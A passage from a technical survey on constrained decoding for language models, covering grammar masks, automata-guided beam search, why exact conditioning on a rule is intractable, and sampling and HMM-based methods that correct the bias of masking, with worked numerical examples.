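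A finite automaton can't track unlimited nesting, so current engines handle formats that allow it with a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack that records what is still open. Whether a token is acceptable can then depend on the stack. The engine XGrammar, as *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes it, sorts tokens in advance into those it can always accept, those it can always reject, and those that depend on context, and checks only the last group during generation. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) derives the mask for the entire vocabulary from a single check of the stack. For programming languages, this produces masks up to 700 times faster than the methods it was compared with, and overall generation is nearly as fast as with an unconstrained model.

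How the author writes the rule can still affect the speed. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same set of texts always give the same masks, but one may require a fixed amount of work per token while the other requires work that grows with the square of the text's length. This difference arises in engines that record every way to parse the text, because some grammars allow a great many.

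### Beam search with a temporal rule

The masks so far came from formats, but *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) applies masking to LTLf formulas. A later version of the paper calls its method ABS, for automata-guided beam search. The program compiles the formula into a DFA and computes every state's distance, counting each word as the number of tokens needed to write it. If a text must contain "cat" (one token) and "politician" (three tokens) and then end (one token), the initial state has distance 5.

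Beam search looks for a single highly probable text instead of drawing tokens at random. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called beams, extends each by every possible token, and retains the best-scoring results. Collura and colleagues remove every extension whose distance exceeds the number of tokens left.

They also address a weakness of plain masks. A mask for an obligation does nothing until the deadline is close, and then forces the missing words into a text that may have no natural place for them. Their program therefore raises the score of any token that shortens the distance d, moving it part of the way towards the score of the model's favourite token. With k tokens left, the share of the way is

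α = α_min + (1 − α_min) · min(1, (d/k)^γ)

With α_min = 0.5 and γ = 1, a text at distance 5 gets α = 0.625 when 20 tokens remain and α = 1 when 5 remain. At the end, the program ranks the surviving texts by the model's own probabilities, without the added push.

Collura and colleagues prove soundness by the same induction as above, but their pseudocode can reject a valid completion when a word has several tokens. Suppose "politician" is still missing and exactly four tokens remain, three for the word and one for the end. After the first piece of the word, three tokens remain, but the automaton has not yet read a complete word, so the distance is still four and the program rejects the piece. That beam then has no permitted extension. The push makes this case unlikely, and the search can continue with other beams. An automaton lifted to tokens, as in Koo and colleagues' construction, avoids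 the problem because every piece of a word moves it to a new state.

The first experiment used sequences of clothing images, with thirteen rules for which items a person can wear together and in what order. An ordinary image classifier labelled 91.03 per cent of the images correctly and got 64.09 per cent of the sequences entirely right. With the automaton and ten beams, the same classifier reached 95.58 and 80.66 per cent. The rules helped because every test sequence obeyed them, so they excluded only wrong answers.

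The second experiment used CommonGen, a test in which a model must write a sentence containing a few given words. With GPT-2 large, both TRIDENT and Ctrl-G, which guides the model with a hidden Markov model, included all the words in every sentence. TRIDENT scored higher than Ctrl-G on two measures of similarity to human-written sentences (48.7 against 45.2 on ROUGE-L, 47.9 against 32.1 on BLEU-4) and slightly lower on two others (15.7 against 16.0 on CIDEr, 29.3 against 30.8 on SPICE). It ran 4.7 times as fast as Ctrl-G with 4 beams and 1.3 times as fast with 128.

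A harder version also prescribes the order of the words, which makes it a true temporal rule. TRIDENT with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied in every case. OpenAI's models were given only the written instruction, and GPT-4o complied in 73.9 per cent of cases, GPT-4 in 83.3 per cent and the reasoning model o1 in 99.8 per cent. These models are now old, and o1 already complied almost fully without enforcement. The quality scores were similar across the models. No results are given for the Llama model without the automaton, so the effect of enforcement on its sentences cannot be judged from this experiment.

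### Sound but not faithful

Masking removes every forbidden trace, but it does not preserve the model's preferences among the permitted ones. To see why, let h(prefix) be the completion probability, the chance that the model's own continuation of a prefix will satisfy the rule. By the definition of conditional probability, exact conditioning draws the next token v with probability

p(v | prefix) · h(prefix v) / h(prefix)

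The numerator is the probability that v comes next and the trace then complies. The denominator is the probability that the trace complies, whichever token comes next. Masking uses p(v | prefix) / Z for every permitted token, which amounts to replacing h(prefix v) with 1 whenever it is above zero. Masking therefore scales a permitted token's probability by the same factor whether the model almost always or almost never breaks the rule after it.

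Take a rule that requires a two-event trace to end in c. The model begins with n (probability 0.9) or a (0.1). After n it continues with c only 1 per cent of the time, and after a it does so 99 per cent of the time. Both first events are permitted, because c can follow either, so the mask changes nothing at the first step. At the second step it forces c:

| | n, c | a, c | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
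| Model alone | 0.9% | 9.9% | 89.2% |
| Masking | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Exact conditioning | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0% |

Without masking, the model's output satisfies the rule with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108, and n, c accounts for 0.009/0.108, or 8.3 per cent, of that. Masking therefore produces n almost eleven times as often as exact conditioning would. It multiplies the probability of n, c by 100 and leaves that of a, c nearly unchanged, whereas exact conditioning multiplies both by 9.3.

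Masking is sometimes exact. In the earlier example, the sessions were "a, r" (0.6), "r" (0.3) and "n" (0.1). Rule A removes r at the first step, and no later event can break the rule. The completion probability is therefore 1 for both a and n, and masking gives them the correct probabilities, 0.86 and 0.14. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that a masked step is exact if and only if the completion probability is the same for all permitted tokens.

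They also measured the difference on real models using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts, the distance between masked Qwen3-8B and exact conditioning was between 0.17 and 0.68. For strings of 16 balanced brackets, it was 0.996. This case is extreme because the unmasked model produced a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. A separate experiment on the same kind of strings gave 0.418.

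The remedy would be to multiply by h, but computing it is intractable for language models in general.

### Effects on quality and reasoning

Unfaithful samples matter most to people who use the model's probabilities, for instance to estimate how common each answer is by drawing many outputs. Most users want one good output, and the evidence is mixed on whether unfaithful sampling matters for them.

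Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that masking does no harm. The masked probability of a complete answer y is its original probability divided by the sums from step 3 of the algorithm:

p(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

None of these sums is larger than one, so masking never makes a permitted answer less probable. If the correct answer obeys the rule, masking cannot lower expected accuracy, provided the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same.

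The proof is right, but it compares masking with a system that counts every invalid output as a failure and does not retry. Suppose a, c is the correct output in the example above. Masking raises its probability from 9.9 to 10 per cent, but it also raises the probability of the wrong output n, c from 0.9 to 90 per cent. Almost all the failures that a program could have detected are replaced by wrong outputs that look valid. Without masking, a program that discarded invalid outputs and tried again would need about nine attempts on average, but would be right 91.7 per cent of the time. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this danger "wrong answer, valid schema" and describes it as more serious for models with fewer than three billion parameters, for which keeping to the format can be a substantial part of the task.

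Lee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the mask from the effect of asking for a format in the first place. They gave six open-weight models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and requested answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The averages were:

| | Valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and masked | 92.2% | 55.7% |

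Most of the loss came from asking for a format rather than from the mask. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant change, 36 showed it without a mask and 3 showed it only with the mask. The models tended to write shorter answers when asked for a format, and were most likely to go wrong where the length changed most. When they answered freely and then converted the answer to the format in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2.

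Verma's chapter "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request" reaches the opposite conclusion, and masking did have some large effects that don't show in Lee and colleagues' averages. Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points in mathematics when asked for JSON, and 12.7 points when the mask was added to the request. The small commercial model gpt-5.4-nano lost 2.7 points when asked for XML, and 59.4 when the mask was added. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Its predecessor didn't have this problem with the same mask, so the cause is probably how OpenAI trained the newer model. Three recent commercial models, including gpt-5.4-nano, lost little or nothing from the request alone.

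Nguyen and colleagues agree that the request explains most of the loss, but they find that masks help, while Lee and colleagues find that masks hurt slightly. Scoring explains part of the difference. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning, so they looked for the correct answer even in malformed output. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if a program could not extract it, since such an answer would also fail in a working system.

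Nguyen and colleagues also put more knowledge into their masks. One task was to join the last letters of four names, and their mask required exactly four letters. With the same unconstrained reasoning beforehand, the mask raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 60.7 to 66.1 per cent and that of Qwen3.5-9B from 86.8 to 89.9 per cent. Rules about valid answers improved accuracy by up to 17.4 per cent, but results were mixed for rules about the reasoning itself. Forcing the models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6 per cent.

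Other studies also find gains when a rule excludes real mistakes. Nagy and colleagues masked programs for type errors, such as adding a number to a piece of text, and got correct programs more often than with masks for grammar alone. Like the mask for tool names, their check must allow any partial text that can still become valid. For example, "1 + myString" looks like a type error but can become "1 + myString.length". *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) covers models that determine the order in which they fill in a text's tokens. When one of them, Dream-7B, drew tokens at random instead of taking the most probable ones, its accuracy on function calls in JSON fell from 63.9 to 22.3 per cent. Enforcing the format nearly restored its accuracy. However, this method is more than a mask, since it also recalculates the probabilities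 given the rule and uses them to decide which tokens to fill in first.

Rule A resembles the rules about valid answers, because a correct session never contains an early read. Its mask also needs to cover only the tool calls, so the agent can reason in free text beforehand. Rule B is riskier because, at the deadline, the mask forces the agent to call the close tool even if the model gave that call almost no probability. The agent may then close the case with a meaningless reason, much as gpt-5.4-nano filled in its answer field. That session would satisfy the formula but leave the customer's problem unsolved.

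## Why exact conditioning is intractable and what sampling recovers

A program could condition exactly on a rule, token by token, if it knew, for every prefix, the probability that the finished trace will satisfy the rule. Pachet and Roy proved that computing these probabilities is intractable in general, and their proof uses only a very simple rule. Sampling methods avoid this computation by generating many candidate traces and then discarding, reweighting or revising them.

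### The fixed-length theorem

The theorem covers models that have a short description and whose next-token probabilities a program can compute exactly in polynomial time. Let Z_L be the probability that the model's text ends at the L-th token, counting the end symbol. Computing Z_L is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula.

The proof turns any formula with m yes-or-no variables into a model that generates text as follows:

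1. The first m tokens are random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability ½. Together they assign a truth value to every variable.
2. If the bits satisfy the formula, the next token is the end symbol with probability 1.
3. If they do not, the next token is one of two filler symbols, with probability ½ each, and the end symbol follows.

Every next-token probability is cheap to compute, because checking one assignment takes a single pass through the formula. Each assignment has probability 1/2ᵐ, and the text ends at token m + 1 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. Therefore

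Z_{m+1} = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2ᵐ

Three of the eight assignments satisfy the formula (x ∨ y) ∧ z (101, 011 and 111), so Z₄ = 3/8. An algorithm that could quickly compute Z_{m+1} for every such model could also quickly count the solutions of every formula.

The rule "The text has exactly m events before the end" is trivial to express. Its DFA has m + 2 states, and for m = 3 its LTLf formula is X X ¬X true. Compiling the rule better would not help, because the difficulty lies in the model. All prefixes of m bits lead to the same automaton state, but some have completion probability 1 and others 0. This difference arises only because the model depends on the whole prefix.

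The argument still holds for a softmax, which cannot produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If every next-token distribution is off by at most ε, Z_{m+1} changes by at most (m + 1)ε. Rounding still recovers the correct count if (m + 1)ε is less than half of 1/2ᵐ.

The same construction makes it unlikely that any fast program can draw exact samples, even one that never computes Z. Conditioned on ending at token m + 1, the model's output is a random satisfying assignment, so a fast exact sampler would find a solution to any formula that has one. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this. Masked decoding is fast on a softmax version of this model because it lets the model write m random bits and then forces the end symbol, whether or not the bits satisfy the formula. Both methods always obey the length rule, but if the formula has 20 variables and a single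 solution, an exact sampler almost always returns that solution, while masked decoding returns it about once in a million runs.

Some users want the most probable permitted text instead of a random sample. Pachet and Roy use the same model to show that finding it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a formula has a solution. A text whose bits satisfy the formula has probability 1/2ᵐ. Any other text has half that, because the two filler symbols split the probability equally. The most probable text therefore contains a solution whenever one exists. The problem is NP-hard even without a rule, and also under a rule that only lists the allowed tokens at each position. Beam search with a mask finds a permitted text but doesn't guarantee that it is the most probable one.

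### What remains possible

The theorem is about the worst case, and masking may be nearly exact for a particular model and rule. Alpay and Senturk bound the distortion at a single step by the spread of the completion probabilities among the permitted tokens, so the distortion is small when those probabilities are similar. Developers do not build language models around hard counting problems, but a capable model might behave much like the theorem's construction if its prompt asked it to generate random bits and to stop immediately if they satisfied a given formula.

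Sampling also makes it easy to get a rough estimate of P(φ), the probability that the model's output satisfies the rule, when P(φ) is not too small. With 10,000 samples, the share of compliant traces has a standard error of about 0.003 if P(φ) is 0.108, but if P(φ) is one in ten million, the samples will almost certainly contain no compliant trace.

Soundness does not depend on any of these probabilities, because the mask described earlier needs only the automaton and the number of tokens left. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) proves that this is also the least restrictive mask that works for every model. If a mask allows even one more token, some model's output breaks the rule.

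Some rules fall outside the theorem because they concern only the beginning of the trace. To condition exactly on "the session begins with an authentication", a program writes the authentication itself and lets the model continue. Rule A is harder because a session can stay in "not yet authenticated" for any length of time, and the risk of an early read depends on everything the model does before authenticating. Fixing the end of a text is also hard. Pachet and Roy show that filling a gap between a given beginning and a given ending includes the fixed-length problem as a special case.

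Exact conditioning is also tractable for some models. If a model's predictions depend on the past only through a state with a limited number of values, a program can combine that state with the automaton's state and add up the probabilities step by step. Diffusion language models are a partial case. At each step they predict all the missing tokens independently of one another, and *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* shows how to sample exactly from these predictions under an automaton. The sampling is exact for that step's predictions, and the program must repeat the calculation at every step.

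### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling, described earlier, draws complete traces until one complies. It is faithful for any model and any rule that a program can check, and it takes 1/P(φ) attempts on average. In the earlier example, where a two-event trace had to end in c and P(φ) was 0.108, the average is about 9.3 attempts, and only 0.3 per cent of runs need more than 50. Since the semantic loss is −log P(φ), the average number of attempts is e raised to that loss.

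For strict formats, the number of attempts needed per valid output becomes impractical. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for test files for the SQLite database engine. Only 2 of 500 attempts fitted the required grammar, or about one in 250.

A program can reduce the waste by learning from each attempt. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) stores the prefixes of all attempts in a tree. It also records which next tokens the rule forbids after each prefix, and subtracts the probability of all these forbidden continuations from later draws.

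Suppose the first attempt in the two-event example is n, n. After the first n, every event except c is forbidden, and the forbidden events have a combined probability of 0.99. The program therefore reduces the weight of starting with n from 0.9 to 0.009 and leaves the weight of starting with a at 0.1. The next attempt starts with n in 8.3 per cent of cases, and the chance that it complies rises from 10.8 to 99.1 per cent. The method stays exact because it removes only traces that would have been rejected and still rejects any other violation it draws.

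In tests on XML files, the program needed 440 attempts to produce 100 valid files, while plain rejection sampling did not reach 100 within 2,000 attempts. For molecules written as text, it needed 183 attempts on average instead of 793. The program helps much less when violations become visible only late. If a rule requires a certain token at position 20, each failed attempt rules out only one of a huge number of possible beginnings. Rule B is difficult for the same reason, because a session can break it only by ending. With one SQL grammar, no exact method produced 100 valid files from the Qwen models within the limit.

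### Learning the completion probabilities

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first stated the problem of following a grammar while keeping the model's relative probabilities. In its example, the model Mixtral is asked for a binary string that ends in 1, which it produces about 90 per cent of the time. The grammar permits 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1. With a mask enforcing this grammar, the output ended in 1 only 30 per cent of the time, because the model often started with 0, and from there the mask allowed only 00000.

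Park and colleagues' algorithm, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), starts as ordinary masked decoding, which in effect sets its estimate of every viable prefix's completion probability to 1. After each output, ASAp goes back through the output's prefixes, lowers these estimates by the probability of the tokens that the mask removed, and uses the new estimates for the next output. The estimates never fall below the true values and provably converge to them as the number of outputs grows.

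In the two-event example, ASAp's first output is n, c with probability 90 per cent, the same as with a mask. If the first output is n, c, the estimate for n drops from 1 to its true value, 0.01. Averaged over both possible first outputs, the second output is n, c with probability 16 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent under exact conditioning.

ASAp uses much the same information as the method of Parys and colleagues, but it returns every output instead of rejecting some. Each output obeys the grammar, but the sampling is biased, and on realistic tasks the bias can last a long time. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. On the SQLite task, its first 100 outputs were further from the exact distribution than those of plain masking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the slow convergence to rules that a model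 can break in very many ways, because ASAp has to discover each error before it can account for it.

A program can also estimate completion probabilities in advance. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a small correction learned from 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. It uses the state of the parser, the program that tracks the grammar, to estimate how likely the model is to finish correctly. This takes little compute, but two prefixes in the same state get the same estimate even if the model would continue them very differently, as happens in the hardness proof.

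### Sequential Monte Carlo

Masking divides the probability of a complete trace by Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ, the product of the sums from each masked step. Importance sampling can correct this bias by generating several masked traces, called particles, weighting each by its product, and picking one with probability proportional to its weight. In the two-event example, n, c has weight 0.01 and a, c has weight 0.99. Ten particles typically include nine copies of n, c and one of a, c. The total weights are then 0.09 and 0.99, which gives n, c the correct probability of 8.3 per cent.

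Sequential Monte Carlo applies the correction during generation. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps:

1. Extend each unfinished particle by one masked token.
2. Multiply its weight by that step's Z and by the result of any further check.
3. If the weights have become very unequal, draw a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to weight. Promising traces are then likely to have several copies, and poor ones tend to disappear.

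The further checks can be too slow for a mask, which has to consider every token in the vocabulary. Loula and colleagues ran partial programs on test cases and simulated plans. Their accuracy with ten particles shows how much each component contributed on two tasks, writing database queries in SQL and stating the goal of a plan in a formal language:

| | SQL queries | Plan goals |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 53.1% | 6.3% |
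| Mask | 55.9% | 8.6% |
| Mask and weights | 59.7% | 8.3% |
| Mask, weights, further checks and resampling | 62.0% | 41.9% |

Correcting the bias helped with SQL but not with plan goals, where the large gain came from the additional checks and the resampling. Loula and colleagues also estimated how far each method diverged from the exact distribution, using one representative problem from each of four tasks. On all four, the methods that corrected the weights came significantly closer to the exact distribution than the one that did not.

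Adding further checks can also lower scores. In a test with ten particles in *GrammarRL* (2026), sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.236 on one task, while taking the most probable permitted token scored 0.339. The particle weights included task-specific checks as well as the bias correction, so the result does not isolate the correction's effect.

As the number of particles grows, the output converges to exact conditioning. The number needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the exact distribution from the masked one. In the two-event example the divergence is 1.83, and e^1.83 is about 6, so a few dozen particles are enough. In the model from the hardness proof, where only one of 2ᵐ assignments is a solution, the divergence is m · log 2, so the method needs on the order of 2ᵐ particles.

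This divergence is at most −log P(φ), the corresponding value for rejection sampling, and can be far smaller. Suppose a model starts its answer with the required opening bracket only one time in a million, but always completes the format correctly after that bracket. Rejection sampling needs a million attempts on average. Masking is exact with a single particle, because it permits only one first token and the model makes no format errors after it.

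### Faster checks and better proposals

Sequential Monte Carlo needs the value of Z at every step, which is slow to compute for a rule without a precompiled automaton. The method in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) checks only the tokens it draws. It draws a token from the model's distribution and, if the token breaks the rule, removes it and draws again from the rest. The accepted token has exactly the same distribution as with a full mask, and the number of rejections cannot exceed the number of forbidden tokens.

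To estimate Z, the program continues until it has accepted a second token, which it uses only for the estimate. If it rejected n tokens in total, and those rejected before the first acceptance had a combined probability of ψ, the estimate is

Ẑ = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

Take a step where a read is forbidden and has probability 0.4, so that the true Z is 0.6. Three outcomes are possible:

| Draws | Probability | Estimate |
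|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 0.36 | 1 |
| Read rejected after the first acceptance | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Read rejected before the first acceptance | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The average is 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.6. Individual estimates can be far off, but sequential Monte Carlo still converges to the right distribution if the estimates are correct on average.

On a task of matching complex text patterns, this way of drawing tokens took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.91 seconds for a full mask, and usually checked only two or three tokens per step. Adding the weights and five particles raised accuracy from 78.1 to 90.3 per cent for JSON and from 18 to 52.8 per cent for plan goals, but did not improve it for molecules or text patterns. JSON accuracy here means only that the document was valid, so nearly a tenth of the outputs still broke the rule. The check used during generation could detect only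 some violations before the document was complete. A weighted sampler is sound only if its mask is strict enough or a final check can withhold the output.

A token limit can cause the same failure, because most current masks ignore how many tokens are left. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, ran sequential Monte Carlo with such a mask on function calls in JSON, with a limit of 128 tokens. Raising the number of particles from 4 to 16 increased the share of valid outputs only from 95.3 to 95.4 per cent. A mask that also counts the remaining tokens made every output valid. It slowed generation by 10 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the ordinary mask.

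Dang and colleagues then improved the proposal, the distribution from which the particles draw their next tokens. They combined the language model's probabilities with estimates from a hidden Markov model (HMM), a simpler sequence model for which exact conditioning on an automaton is feasible. On SQL queries, the accuracy depended on the number of particles:

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
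|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Mask with token limit | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Mask with token limit and HMM | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

Weighting the particles corrects errors in the HMM, but with only one particle there is nothing to reweight and the errors remain in the output. The same correction lets the method use NFAs, even though the HMM calculation counts a string once for every accepting path. This was useful for the SQL grammar, whose token-level NFA had 31,858 states, because constructing the DFA ran out of memory. Depending on its size, the HMM made generation 3.1 to 10.2 times slower than unconstrained generation.

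### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues improve one trace by repeated revision. Their program starts with a masked trace y, keeps a randomly chosen beginning of it and generates a new ending with the mask. It then accepts the new trace y′ with probability

min(1, p(y′) · q(y | y′) / (p(y) · q(y′ | y)))

Here q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. If the program rejects the proposal, it keeps y for that step. The unknown P(φ) cancels because it would appear in both the numerator and the denominator. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard form of Markov chain Monte Carlo.

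In the simplest variant, the program generates each proposal from scratch, and the formula reduces to the ratio of the two traces' weights. The program always accepts a move from n, c to a, c, because a, c has 99 times the weight. It accepts the reverse move about 1 per cent of the time.

Every trace in the chain obeys the rule, so the program can stop at any time and return a valid trace. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the distance to exact conditioning never increases from step to step and tends to zero, provided the program sometimes restarts from the beginning. They do not prove a rate of convergence. In tests on 36 programming and parsing problems, ten steps reduced the measured divergence by an average factor of 5.1 for the variant that always restarts, and by 2.1 and 2.4 for two variants that keep part of the trace.

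Lower divergence did not always mean more useful output. The SQLite test files served as starting inputs for a fuzzer, a program that searches for bugs by running many altered inputs. With files from masked decoding, the fuzzer reached 28.3 per cent of the engine's code branches, and with files from ten-step chains it reached up to 33.7 per cent. But among the three variants, files from those closer to the exact distribution reached slightly fewer branches. The tests covered one language model and two software libraries.

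### Convergence and finite budgets

A proof of convergence does not give the error after ten particles or ten steps, but for the two-event example it can be calculated. The table shows the probability of n, c under each method for a given limit on the number of traces generated. The correct value is 8.3 per cent. The last column is for rejection sampling that uses a masked trace if all earlier attempts fail.

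| Traces generated | Importance sampling | Markov chain with restarts | Rejection with masked fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 39.0% | 37.2% | 37.5% |
| 50 | 10.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

With ten traces, all three methods still produce n, c more than four times too often. This error may not be detectable from the particles. In 35 per cent of runs, all ten particles are n, c, so their weights are equal and the effective sample size, a common measure of how well the particles represent the target, is at its maximum.

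The methods in the two right-hand columns do have an error bound at a finite budget. Rejection sampling fails in all k attempts with probability (1 − P(φ))ᵏ, and the masked fallback introduces an error only in that case. The same expression bounds the total variation distance for the chain with restarts after k steps, because masking never makes a permitted trace less probable than it was under the model. For P(φ) = 0.108, 50 steps reduce the bound to 0.3 per cent. If P(φ) is one in ten million, the bound is useless for any realistic k, although the actual error may be much smaller. Calculating the bound also requires P(φ), which a program can estimate only if some unrestricted samples comply.

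Parys and colleagues make the related criticism that methods exact only in the limit have no principled stopping rule. Every trace their own method accepts is an exact sample, but nobody can predict how long each will take. On SQL queries it needed 1.11 attempts per query and answered 57.8 per cent correctly. Ten-step Markov chains reached 56.9 per cent and sequential Monte Carlo with Lipkin and colleagues' sampler 56.7 per cent, each with ten traces per query. These differences are within the variation between runs, but masking was clearly lower at 52.5 per cent. Plain rejection sampling reached 57.6 per cent and needed about two attempts per query, because the model usually followed the grammar without help.

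## Tractable models that make the conditioning exact

Exact conditioning requires the completion probability of every prefix, which no known program can compute efficiently for language models in general. Programs can compute it exactly for some simpler models, so several research groups have used such a model to supply the probabilities. The output then always obeys the rule, and the remaining error comes mainly from the difference between the simpler model and the language model.

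### A rule inside the output layer

The idea appeared first in networks that predict a whole structured output at once, such as a path across a map. The semantic loss leaves forbidden outputs with some probability unless the network's output layer excludes them. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) designed such a layer in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*.

The layer multiplies two circuits. One is the rule's logical circuit c, which has the value 1 for permitted outputs and 0 for forbidden ones. The other is a probabilistic circuit q, a graph of weighted sums and products that gives every complete output a probability. The network computes the weights of q from the input x. The layer then rescales the product:

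p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(y) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the total probability that q assigns to permitted outputs. If the two circuits divide the output into parts in the same way, their product is also a circuit, and a single pass through it computes Z(x).

In this example, each session has two events and Rule A applies. A circuit mixes account sessions and general sessions in equal shares. In account sessions, the first event is a with probability 0.9 and n otherwise, and the second is r with probability 0.9 and n otherwise. In general sessions, the first event is always n, and the second is n with probability 0.9 and r otherwise.

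| | a, r | a, n | n, n | n, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit q | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.455 | 0.095 |
| After multiplying and rescaling | 0.448 | 0.050 | 0.503 | 0 |

The mixture makes reads more likely after an authentication, which a network with independent outputs cannot do. The probability q assigns to the session n, r does not affect the ratios among the other sessions, so training does not have to suppress violations. Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on pathfinding, preference learning and classification with a hierarchy of labels. It was more accurate than competing methods, and its outputs never broke a rule.

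This design does not carry over directly to large language models. The layer needs a distribution over complete outputs, expressed as a circuit, but a transformer computes each next-token probability from the whole prefix. Pachet and Roy's hardness result makes it very unlikely that every such model has a compact circuit. Replacing the transformer's output with a circuit over all texts of several hundred tokens would avoid the problem but discard the model people want to use. Developers also train the layer together with its rule, while a language model has to follow rules that users write after training.

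### A hidden Markov model beside the language model

*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) introduced GeLaTo, which pairs the language model with a simpler model. GeLaTo handled only rules that require certain keywords to appear. Zhang, Kung and colleagues extended the method to every rule that has a DFA in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024), and called the result Ctrl-G.

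The simpler model is a hidden Markov model (HMM). At each step, an HMM moves from its current hidden state to a new one with fixed probabilities, then produces a token with probabilities that depend only on the new hidden state. The past affects the future only through the current hidden state. A DFA has the same property with its own state, so a program can track both states together.

Ctrl-G works in four steps:

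1. Draw many texts from the language model and train an HMM to predict them. This happens once for each language model, whatever rules come later.
2. Compile the rule into a DFA.
3. Compute a table B, working backwards from the end of the text. B(z, s, k) is the probability that an HMM in hidden state z produces k more tokens that take the DFA from state s to an accepting state.
4. Generate the text. At each step, multiply the language model's probability for every token by the HMM's completion probability after that token, rescale, and draw.

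With no tokens left, B is 1 if s is accepting and 0 otherwise. The other entries follow from

B(z, s, k) = Σ p(z′ | z) · p(v | z′) · B(z′, s′, k − 1)

The sum covers all new hidden states z′ and all tokens v, and s′ is the DFA state that v leads to from s. The program pads shorter texts so that all texts have the same length.

Suppose an HMM for the customer-service agent has two hidden states, "busy" and "finishing", and three events, o, c and n. From "busy" it stays busy with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts finishing, which it never leaves. When busy, it produces o, c and n with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. When finishing, it produces c and n with probability 0.5 each. For Rule B (a close after every open), the table is:

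| Events to come | Busy, clear | Busy, in debt | Finishing, clear | Finishing, in debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.669 | 0.340 | 1 | 0.75 |

Now suppose the agent has just opened a case and two events remain. The HMM must be in "busy", since only that state produces o. If the next event is c, the HMM could have produced it while still busy (probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08) or while finishing (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10). It is therefore finishing with probability 0.56, and the completion probability after c is 0.44 × 0.76 + 0.56 × 1, or about 0.89. The program does the same for o and n and combines the results with the language model's own probabilities:

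| Next event | Language model | Completion probability (HMM) | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o | 0.1 | 0.180 | 0.018 | 5% |
| c | 0.2 | 0.893 | 0.179 | 49% |
| n | 0.7 | 0.235 | 0.165 | 46% |

A mask would leave the language model's probabilities unchanged here, because one event would still remain to close the case. Ctrl-G raises the probability of c before the deadline forces it.

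Zhang and colleagues show the difference with the rule that a sentence must end with "in the park". A masking tool wrote a fragment about a suspect and added the phrase without a space before it. Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

Generating n tokens takes on the order of nmh² steps with an HMM of h hidden states and a DFA of m transitions, where all the tokens that lead from one DFA state to the same next state count as one transition. In tests, the time per token grew roughly in proportion to the size of the DFA. The time Ctrl-G added per token did not depend on the length of the text, but the language model's own time per token grew with length, so the relative overhead shrinks as texts get longer.

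### Compliance does not depend on the quality of the HMM

If a prefix has no permitted continuation, its completion probability is zero under every HMM, so Ctrl-G never chooses a token that leads to it. At the last step, only tokens that lead to an accepting state have a weight above zero. A badly trained HMM therefore makes the text worse without making it break the rule. This guarantee needs the same premises as a mask that counts the remaining tokens, and it also requires at least one permitted token to have a positive probability under both the language model and the HMM.

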